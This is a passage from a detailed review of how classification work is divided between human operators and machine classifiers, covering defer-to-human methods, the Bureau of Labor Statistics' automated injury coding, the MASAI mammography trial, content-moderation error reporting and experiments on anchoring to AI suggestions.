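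If several operators label each case, their consensus can serve as y, and an individual operator's label can then be marked wrong. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2023) goes further and defines the correct label as the experts' consensus. That is reasonable where the category is a matter of judgement, but it means that errors the experts share are counted as correct.

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies the case where the same fallible people label the training data and receive the deferred cases. Suppose 80 percent of a company's recruiters are always right about applicants from group B but right only half the time about group A, and the other 20 percent are the reverse. A recruiter chosen at random is right about 90 percent of group B and 60 percent of group A. Keswani and colleagues prove that training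 on the pipeline's own decisions does not shrink this gap. They address the problem by using outside information, such as recruiters' backgrounds, to match people to cases from the start, which works only if that information is good.

### Tired operators and limited time

The methods described so far assume that an operator is equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. The paper's rejector also uses how far the operator is into the session and whether recent answers were right, so it leaves more cases to the classifier as the operator tires.

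The test used photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy declined most sharply, system accuracy rose from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. For the other two, it rose by one to two points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Information about the operator's latest answers added at most 0.36 points unless the operator departed from that pattern.

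*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then falling as they handle more cases. Each case sent to a person can therefore make their later answers worse. The system plans the whole session, with upper and lower limits on how many cases people receive. It beat methods that ignore fatigue, but the tests used only simulated people, whose fatigue followed a formula the researchers had chosen.

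Staff time is also limited. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, consider people and models that must each handle a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best rule subtracts an amount from each one's expected accuracy on a case and gives the case to whoever has the highest result. The amount is larger for those whose time is scarcer. With one classifier and one pool of operators, this means sending operators the cases where their advantage over the classifier is greatest. Suppose an operator has time to review only one of two cases. The classifier has a 50 percent chance of being right on the first and the operator 52 percent, while on the second the chances are 80 and 95 percent. A confidence threshold would send the operator the first case, although reviewing the second improves the chance of a correct answer by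 15 percentage points rather than 2.

The penalty for sending a case to review should also rise when work piles up. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a case goes to review if the classifier's expected accuracy is below 1 − M/c, where c is the penalty for an error and M is the penalty for adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. If c is 10 and M is 1, the threshold is 0.9. If a backlog raises M to 3, the threshold falls to 0.7. They assume that reviewers are always right, so the confidence threshold changes with the queue, but the model doesn't learn which cases operators find hard.

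Alves and colleagues developed a method for a fraud-detection task that accounts for both individual workload limits and unequal error costs. It reduced misclassification costs by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods, although the nine fraud analysts in each team were simulated.

Systems like these need records of when each person was right. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor workers, and want the records used only to decide who gets which case. A handover also changes what the records mean, which is another reason for caution.

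### Falling scores without falling skill

Suppose operators classify 10,000 cases a month and get 85 percent right. The organisation then gives the classifier the 7,000 cases it is most confident about, and it gets 97 percent of them right. Operators keep the 3,000 hard cases, of which they have always got 70 percent right.

| Cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 easier cases | 6,400 (91.4%), by operators | 6,790 (97%), by the classifier |
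| 3,000 hard cases | 2,100 (70%), by operators | 2,100 (70%), by operators |
| All 10,000 | 8,500 (85%) | 8,890 (88.9%) |

The system as a whole improves by 3.9 percentage points. The operators' measured accuracy falls from 85 to 70 percent, although their skill has not changed, because the machine now handles the cases on which they scored 91.4 percent.

The difference between 97 and 70 percent is also not a reason to give the classifier the remaining cases. If it got only 55 percent of these hard cases right, handing them over would lower the system's accuracy to 84.4 percent, below that of operators working alone.

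If a manager keeps an old target of 80 percent, the typical operator will now miss it. It is fairer to compare the operators' new scores with their earlier scores on similar cases, or to have them classify a random sample of all cases without seeing the classifier's answers. Comparisons between colleagues also become unreliable. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best operator, that operator may have the lowest score in the team.

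The handover reduces the workload by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of cases. Suppose an easy case takes two minutes and a hard one six. The handover removes 70 percent of the cases but only 44 percent of the work, which falls from 32,000 minutes a month to 18,000. If the organisation cuts staff hours by 70 percent, operators have 9,600 minutes to do 18,000 minutes of work. They would have to rush or build up a backlog, and their accuracy on hard cases would probably fall below 70 percent.

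Operators paid per case also earn less, because they now finish ten cases an hour, down from almost 19 with the old mix. The rate per case would have to be nearly 1.9 times as high to keep their hourly earnings the same. If they also get a bonus for accuracy, they lose even more unless the employer resets the accuracy target for the harder mix.

### An experiment on who should delegate

In these systems the machine decides which cases people get, but people could instead choose which cases to give the machine. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in three studies with 1,506 online workers. Each worker had 100 photographs, with ten possible categories for each, such as breeds of dog, and earned five cents per correct answer. The machine was GoogLeNet, an image classifier that was good for its time.

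| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, with the option of delegating to the machine | 74.0% |
| The machine alone | 77.0% |
| The machine, delegating to people | 87.0% |

The researchers calculated the last result afterwards by combining the machine's answers with those of 146 people who had each classified every image unaided. The machine's answer counted if its probability was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the machine alone.

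This worked because the machine's probabilities were informative. They averaged 0.766, close to its 77 correct answers, and it was right on 98.6 percent of the images it kept. That percentage implies that it made one mistake in about 70 images, and that people got a little under 60 percent of the remaining images right, while the machine would have got only about a fifth of them. People contributed most of the improvement, although their accuracy on these images was well below their average of 71.7 percent on the full set.

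People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone. They sensibly delegated moderately easy images more often than very easy ones, but among hard images their choices were unrelated to difficulty. In the second study, feedback on 50 practice images made no difference. In the third, the researchers advised people to delegate whenever they were less than certain. This raised the share of delegated images from 13 to 34 percent, but accuracy only matched the machine's. People followed the advice, but they were often certain about images they got wrong.

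The workers were not trained specialists, and an experienced injury coder may be better at recognising a difficult report. GoogLeNet is also old, and as classifiers improve, people can help with fewer cases. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an organisation should test how well people judge difficulty before relying on that judgement to divide the work.

### What breaks a threshold

Thresholds are set on past cases, and new cases may differ. New machinery, a different reporting form or a change in how employers describe accidents can lower the classifier's accuracy without lowering its probabilities. This is called drift. If accuracy above the threshold fell from 97 to 90 percent, the classifier would get 700 of the 7,000 automated cases wrong instead of 210.

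Operators see only the cases below the threshold, so their daily work won't reveal the classifier's mistakes above it. Saketos and colleagues explain that when the system underestimates the classifier's accuracy at some confidence level, it sends those cases to people, whose answers correct the estimate, but when it overestimates the accuracy, it accepts the cases without review and the estimate stays wrong. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate until people have reviewed enough cases. Once a confidence level passes the threshold, only an audit of cases that no operator sees can detect a later decline in accuracy. Measure also advises handing cases over slowly, which at least limits how many cases an unexpected problem can affect.

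Drift affects operators too. If experienced staff leave and their replacements get fewer hard cases right, the best threshold falls even though the classifier is unchanged.

A classifier cannot assign a code that was added after it was trained. Suppose a revised codebook gives electric scooters their own code as a source of injury. The classifier's probabilities must still sum to one across the old codes, so a scooter accident described much like a motorcycle accident may get a probability of 0.97 for "motorcycle". That is above the threshold, so the system accepts the code and no operator has a chance to notice that the case is new.

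A classifier can be confident from the start in errors that operators share. If 98 percent of operators record water instead of the floor, the classifier will give water a probability of about 0.98. Checking calibration against operator labels will not reveal the error, and raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 will not send any of these cases to a person. Even if it did, most operators would record water again. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness, since the model can make the same mistake every time.

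## Three handovers on record: injury coding, breast screening and content moderation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics handover has the fullest public record of the three. The Bureau measured its staff's accuracy before giving the classifier any of their work, and it has published the classifier's share of the coding for every survey year from 2014 to 2023.

### Injury coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

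The Bureau of Labor Statistics shares the work of coding injury reports with state agencies, 42 of which planned to take part in the 2025 survey. According to its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the Bureau had built up rules over the years for catching human coding errors, but coders remained inconsistent. The Bureau began researching automatic coding in 2012. In the 2014 survey, its classifier assigned 26 percent of occupation codes and no other type of code.

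The classifiers in the Bureau's main published comparison learned from about 1.3 million cases collected between 2011 and 2015. If each year supplied about the same number of cases, the machine had assigned roughly 7 percent of the five main codes in those cases, and people had assigned the rest.

The 1,000 gold-standard cases came from the 2011 survey, three years before automatic coding began, so their original codes show how well the Bureau's staff did without a machine. Pairs of the experts who recoded these cases agreed only 70.4 percent of the time, which means the final code often differed from at least one expert's code.

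Measure compared three sets of codes with this gold standard. The first came from the routine process of 2011, in which a person coded each case, a program checked the codes for inconsistencies, and state and national staff reviewed them. The second came from the logistic regression model then in use, which adds up weights for words and word fragments. The third came from a proposed neural network. The table shows the percentage of codes in each set that were correct. It includes a sixth code, the secondary source, which most cases do not need.

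| Code | Routine process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | none | 85.0 |

The network made an average of 39 percent fewer errors than the routine process across the six codes, with reductions ranging from 27 percent for the secondary source to 55 percent for the nature of the injury. It also made 24 percent fewer errors than the older model. Its lead over the next best method was statistically significant on every code.

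Word order accounts for some of the difference between the two models. Oh gives the example of "A man fell on a car" and "A car fell on a man", which contain the same words but describe different accidents. The older model could use pairs of neighbouring words but had no other information about their order. The network processes the words in sequence. It first builds each word from its letters, which helps with misspellings such as "lansaper" for landscaper. It also learns all six codes together, so what it learns for one can help with another.

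The network probably outperforms the routine process partly because coders' scattered mistakes cancel out, but the size of its lead depends on how detailed the codes are. Measure also compared only the first two digits of each code, which identify a broader category. The routine process got 82.1 percent of these broad event categories right and the network 86.7 percent, so the gap shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 4.6. More than 60 percent of the routine process's errors on full event codes were in the right broad category. The older model did slightly worse than the routine process on broad categories of event and source. The network therefore offers much less benefit to someone who only wants to know how many workers fell than to someone who needs to distinguish slips from trips.

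Both the network and the routine process still had difficulty with rare codes. Measure also calculated a score that gives every code equal weight, regardless of frequency. On a scale from 0 to 100, the network scored 44.4 for events and the routine process scored 32.2. These scores are rough because many codes appear a handful of times at most in the 1,000 test cases. They suggest that much of the network's 69.8 percent accuracy on events comes from coding common accidents correctly.

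These results date from 2017, and the Bureau has changed its model twice since. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2021 statement, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, it switched from logistic regression to neural networks with the 2018 survey. The Bureau later replaced the neural network with a transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots. It took an open-source language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on injury reports. Oh dates this change to 2021, whereas the Bureau dates it to survey year 2020 in its 2025 statement. The 39 percent figure doesn't apply to the transformer, which may well be more accurate.

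### How much the classifier took over

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of each code that its classifier assigned:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
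| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

(Measure's paper has the 2015 figures for nature and part of body the other way round.)

These percentages measure how much work the classifier did, not how well. A fall in the table can mean that the confidence threshold is passing doubtful cases to people, as intended, or that the Bureau has raised the threshold.

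The Bureau first used the classifier to assign occupation codes, then added the nature of the injury and the part of the body. It assigned no event codes automatically until 2016, even though the older model had its biggest lead over people on events, at 8.9 percentage points. Events and sources were the codes the model got wrong most often, which may explain why the Bureau waited. A manager can find it hard to approve a machine that is wrong on 39 percent of cases, even if the existing process is wrong on 48 percent.

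Staff spent some of the time they saved on other parts of the survey. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*, Measure said in 2019 that they had more time to contact companies that had not responded and to review the coded results. Some of the improvement in the survey since 2014 may therefore come from better data collection, so comparing the published statistics before and after the handover would not isolate the classifier's effect.

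### The fall in 2020

Between 2019 and 2020, the average of the six percentages fell from 85 to 66, so the share of codes left to people more than doubled, from 15 to 34 percent. The percentage for occupation fell most, from 90 to 65.

COVID-19 is the most likely cause of the drop. Under the codebook used at the time, coders had to put it in nature code 3299, a category for viral diseases without a code of their own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* gives an estimate of 390,020 cases with this code in private industry in 2020. The last published estimate before that was 20 cases, for 2015. The model therefore had almost no earlier examples of a kind of report that suddenly made up a third of all cases involving days away from work. If the classifier had left all of these cases to people and coded the same share of the rest as before, its share of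 nature codes would have fallen from 94 percent to about 63 percent, rather than to the actual 73 percent.

The explanation works less well for occupation. A nurse with COVID-19 has the same job title as a nurse with a strained back, and the Bureau had already adopted new occupation codes in 2019, when the classifier's share rose. The 2017 network used both the job title and the description of the injury to choose an occupation code, so an unfamiliar illness could have lowered its confidence in that code. But something else was probably involved, because occupation also recovered more slowly than the injury codes, reaching only 81 percent in 2021, when nature was back at 95 percent.

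The new model is one possible cause of the fall. If the transformer was introduced in survey year 2020, as the Bureau later stated, the Bureau may have set cautious thresholds until it had seen how the model performed. If it was introduced a year later, it could explain the recovery but not the fall. The Bureau's account of COVID-19 in the survey does not discuss automatic coding, and the dates alone cannot establish the cause.

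There was a shortage of staff, but it is an unlikely cause because it would have given the Bureau a reason to automate more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* reports that the availability of data collection staff affected the 2019 and 2020 surveys. The pandemic may therefore have increased manual coding just as it made staff harder to find. An organisation that had cut its coding staff to match the 2019 figures would have had too few coders.

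### The new codebook in 2023

The cause of the second fall is much clearer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* records that a new version of the injury codebook took effect with reference year 2023. The classifier's share of nature codes fell from 95 to 72 percent that year, and its shares of the other four injury codes fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Occupation has a separate codebook, which did not change, and the classifier's share of occupation codes rose from 83 to 89 percent.

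This comparison is unusually good evidence because the injury and occupation codes came from the same reports in the same year. A general problem with the model, the staff or the employers' descriptions should have affected the occupation codes too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same explanation, and had expected a temporary decline because there was less training data for the new codes.

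The Bureau announced in 2022 that the next codebook would have a nature code for coronaviruses. A model trained on reports from 2020 to 2022 would have learned to put COVID-19 under 3299, which was correct in those years but wrong from 2023.

Measure had thought a full return to manual coding was possible, but the classifier still assigned 81 percent of all codes in 2023. The pre-trained transformer could probably reuse much of what it had learned about language. The Bureau must also have had some examples of the new codes, or a way of converting old ones, before the year's coding began.

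Even so, the fall from 92 to 81 percent left people with many more codes to assign. The survey collected an average of about 281,000 cases a year in 2021 and 2022, according to the other part of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. With six codes per case, a classifier that assigns 92 percent of codes leaves about 135,000 a year to people, while one that assigns 81 percent leaves about 320,000. For nature codes alone, the share left to people rose from 5 to 28 percent.

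The people doing this work also had to learn the new codebook. People have to decide how a definition applies to real reports before a model can learn from those decisions, and a mistaken convention adopted in the first year can spread to every later case. The classifier's share of the coding also takes time to recover. When the Bureau wrote its 2025 statement, the classifier had assigned 84 percent of codes in the 2024 survey, and the Bureau expected a return to earlier levels over "the coming years". An organisation whose categories change every decade or so therefore needs people who can code without the machine, even if they have little to code in most years. Otherwise it has to recruit and train them at short notice, when nobody has experience of the new codes.

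### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if software chose which mammograms needed two.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, software that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

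In MASAI, the software set how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked areas for them to check, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The trial therefore combined a partial handover with suggestions, and it cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show how the software would perform alone, or how radiologists would perform with the marks but no reduction in reading.

The saving in work follows almost directly from the scoring. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the manufacturer calibrated the software so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. For every 100 women, 90 need one reading and 10 need two. That makes 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45 percent. The trial measured 44 percent. These figures count readings rather than hours, and an examination with a score of 10 may well take longer than average.

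The main question was whether radiologists would miss more cancers, so the trial's primary outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

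| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the software caused a reduction, although ecancer reports that it did. The trial was designed to show that the new method would not lead to 20 percent more interval cancers. It met that standard, though 18 percent is not far below 20. Radiologists could therefore do 44 percent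 less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

The evidence for an increase in cancers found at screening is much stronger. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 29 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

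The software group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within the two years. The next round of screening might have found them, in which case the women benefit from earlier treatment, but some might never have caused harm and would be treated needlessly.

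*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, since a small invasive cancer can also grow very slowly. The next screening rounds will provide a better test. If the software found cancers early, those rounds should find fewer in that group.

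The same puzzle affects the sensitivity figures, because nobody can count cancers that screening missed and that have not yet caused symptoms. If the standard group had as many cancers as the software group, double reading found about 62 percent of them, not 73.8 percent.

The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A less experienced radiologist who reads alone might rely more on the software's marks. That matters because many Swedish regions have started to use the method, according to the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, who is quoted in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

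### Whether the screening software copies radiologists

The Bureau's classifier learned from its operators' decisions, but the breast screening software mostly did not. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that its developers trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms. These included over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, as well as earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. The earlier mammograms are especially useful because the software learned to call them suspicious, whereas a model trained to copy radiologists would learn to call them healthy.

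Radiologists still influenced the training data, because their suspicions prompt most biopsies. The company keeps the details secret, so it is impossible to say how many undetected cancers were included as healthy breasts.

Checking whether the software makes the same mistakes is a better way to tell whether it is a copy. Lehnen and colleagues studied 15,356 women in Germany using a version that, according to the manufacturer, had the same algorithm. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software served as an independent third reader. Every case that any of the three flagged then went to a consensus meeting for review.

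Together, the two radiologists and the software found 115 cancers. The radiologists found 105, and the software found 102, including ten that both radiologists had missed. The software missed 13 that a radiologist found. They also differed in the types of cancer they detected. The software flagged 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, a type that often forms no distinct lump, while an average radiologist would have found 7. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the software flagged 8, while an average radiologist would have found 10. The difference for triple-negative cancers could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain if the software merely imitates radiologists.

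A second reader is worth having because it makes different mistakes from the first, but those differences also have a downside. Adding the software raised the number of cases for the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women called back from 689 to 838. That is 149 more women called back for ten more cancers, nine of them invasive and all nine of a slow-growing type. MASAI avoided this increase because it used the software to remove readings rather than to add one.

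### Content moderation

Social media companies publish a lot about moderation, but little that allows the kind of comparison the Bureau made. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report what they use automated moderation for, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, must break the accuracy indicators down by language and state how many moderators they have for each language. The Act itself does not specify what standard platforms should compare automated decisions against to identify errors.

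That omission matters a great deal. Suppose a platform's classifier removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5 percent of the wrongful removals and 1 percent of the rest, moderators receive 14,000 appeals. They review them all correctly and restore 5,000 posts. The platform could report that it reversed 0.5 percent of its automated removals, or that 36 percent of appeals succeeded. Both figures would be true, but neither is close to the real error rate of 10 percent. Both also exclude rule-breaking posts that the classifier never acted on.

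Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes, at a time when it was removing millions of posts a day. The estimate covers all of Meta's enforcement, so it is not an error rate for its classifiers. Meta responded by raising the confidence threshold at which its automated systems remove a post, and by waiting for a user report before acting on less serious violations. It accepted that more harmful posts would stay up as a result.

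Companies were cutting moderation teams in the same period. In 2025 the contractor Telus cut about 2,000 jobs in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there. TikTok planned to close a team of about 150 in Berlin, and in August 2025 it put several hundred jobs in Britain at risk. It said at the time that automation removed more than 85 percent of the posts taken down for breaking its rules.

These cuts are weaker evidence of a handover than they look, because TikTok was also moving some of the work to people in other European offices and at outside firms. A classifier that makes 85 percent of removals has not necessarily taken over 85 percent of the work, since moderators also spend time on posts they leave up, which a count of removals excludes.

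### What counted as the right answer

The three records differ most in what each organisation treated as the truth.

| | Standard of correctness | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Injury coding | Codes from three experts working separately, with national staff settling disagreements | Conventions that the experts share with routine coders |
| Breast screening in MASAI | Cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years | Cancers that have not yet come to light |
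| Content moderation | Often a moderator's second look after an appeal | Wrong removals that nobody appeals, and harmful posts that stay up |

The screening trial has the strongest standard, because a tumour exists whether or not a radiologist agrees with the software. But it tested radiologists working with the software, so its results are little evidence of what the software could do alone. The Bureau has no equivalent of a biopsy. Its experts could only apply the codebook more carefully than usual, but they worked from a random sample and could not see the codes they were checking. This is enough to show that the classifier followed the codebook better than the routine process did.

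Appeals have neither advantage, because the sample consists of people who chose to complain and the moderator usually knows the first decision. The moderator and the classifier's training labels may also reflect the same reading of the rules. If that reading is wrong, a classifier that has learned it well and a moderator who applies it carefully will agree on the wrong answer, and the platform's reported accuracy will go up.

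## How operators check a machine that is usually right

A content moderator who reviews an appeal usually knows what the classifier decided, and an injury coder who approves a suggested code sees it on the screen. Survey researchers call this kind of check dependent verification. In independent verification, someone classifies the case again without seeing the first answer and then compares the two.

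Accepting most of a machine's answers can be reasonable. Suppose every accident is either a slip or a trip, the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, an operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree on 26, and the classifier is right in 18 of these. An operator with no other information does best by accepting every suggestion, which gives 90 correct answers but catches none of the classifier's ten errors. To do better, the operator has to recognise the eight disagreements in which the classifier is wrong.

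In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems that carry out tasks, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when they had come to trust the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some went on approving actions and asking for fixes without thinking about the content, so a log of their clicks would make them look more attentive than they were. An operator who has stopped checking a classifier's decisions won't notice if the classifier gets worse.

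### Anchoring on a suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. An operator who has no suggested code for an injury report has to compare several codes, while one who sees a suggestion first may only check whether it is acceptable. In an ambiguous case, several codes would pass that check.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main test, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. They chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

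One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one in a list headed "Suggested tags", one in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one as highlighted options in the form. The researchers also tried the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston. The table gives the New York results for GPT-4.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
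|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least 3 of 5 workers | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least 4 of 5 workers | 24% | 56 to 65% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by all 5 workers | 8% | 28 to 38% |

The suggestions did not save time. Workers who saw them took some seconds longer, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding. Workers across all groups failed those questions 11.6 percent of the time. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted.

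The suggestions also changed what New Yorkers appeared to have said. Workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with the plain list. A health department that relied on the assisted labels would have thought this motive for vaccination almost five times as common as the unassisted labels suggested.

The same shift makes the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single label it is

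F1 = 2 × (excerpts that both the model and the workers labelled) / (excerpts the model labelled + excerpts the workers labelled)

Suppose a model gives a label to 30 excerpts and unassisted workers give it to 20, with 12 in common. F1 is 24/50, or 0.48. Now suppose the workers see the model's suggestions first. They accept ten that they would not have thought of, and leave out three labels of their own that the model didn't suggest. They label 27 excerpts, 22 of which match the model's, and F1 rises to 44/57, or 0.77, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

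The real figures were close to these. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from unassisted workers, and 0.79 when measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On the label for health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

The assisted labels may have been better. The unassisted workers agreed with one another only poorly or moderately, and workers may have overlooked some of the labels they added after seeing a suggestion. The experiment had no gold standard, so it can't show whether the labels improved. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unassisted workers, so the two models may apply the labels in a similar way that differs from how most people apply them. In that case, the suggestions led workers to label as the models do instead of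 using their own interpretation. Either way, labels made with a model's help are unsuitable for evaluating that model, and retraining on them would partly train it on its own answers.

Schroeder and colleagues also point out that suggestions raise agreement between people, because everyone sees the same suggestions. A manager who takes high agreement as a sign of careful work would be misled. It is uncertain how far this applies to specialists. The workers had no training in the subject and the task was deliberately ambiguous, so an injury coder who knows the codebook may be harder to sway.

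### The cost of disagreeing

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it often means finding the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States each check ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 is a category of emissions), which workers marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, had written the statements so that they could control the errors, and experts had already established the true values.

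The experiment had a factorial design, meaning that it varied several conditions independently and tried every combination. There were three conditions with two versions each, which made eight groups:

- Workers who rejected a figure either had to enter the right one or did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate tenth.

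Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections than workers who only had to click "incorrect". They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, so the extra effort made them less willing to object whether or not the figure was wrong. Their accuracy did not suffer: it was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between workers.

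The bonus had no consistent effect. It was small, and nine in ten workers could not win it, so this is weak evidence about how pay could affect checking in a permanent job. Errors in all of the first three figures made no clear difference either, which is more surprising because three errors in a row might be expected to make people more alert.

The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82 percent of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke a definition in the instructions. The nearest equivalent in injury coding is a code that fits the description but breaks a rule in the codebook, and a classifier trained on operators' habits will produce many such codes.

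About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations measure these attitudes when they choose reviewers.

This advice may not hold when the machine is usually right. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and a habit of rejecting answers helps in those conditions. Suppose instead that a classifier gets 970 of 1,000 cases right. A sceptical operator catches 10 percentage points more of its errors than a trusting colleague, but also rejects 5 points more of its correct answers. The sceptic therefore catches three extra errors and wrongly rejects about 49 extra correct answers. This wastes some time if a second person reviews every rejection,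 but if the operator's answer is final, the sceptic makes the records worse.

The same arithmetic applies to requiring operators to supply a correction. When a classifier is very accurate, a rule that discourages changes can raise overall accuracy even though operators miss more of the errors they are there to find. An organisation therefore has to count missed errors and mistaken corrections separately.

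### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

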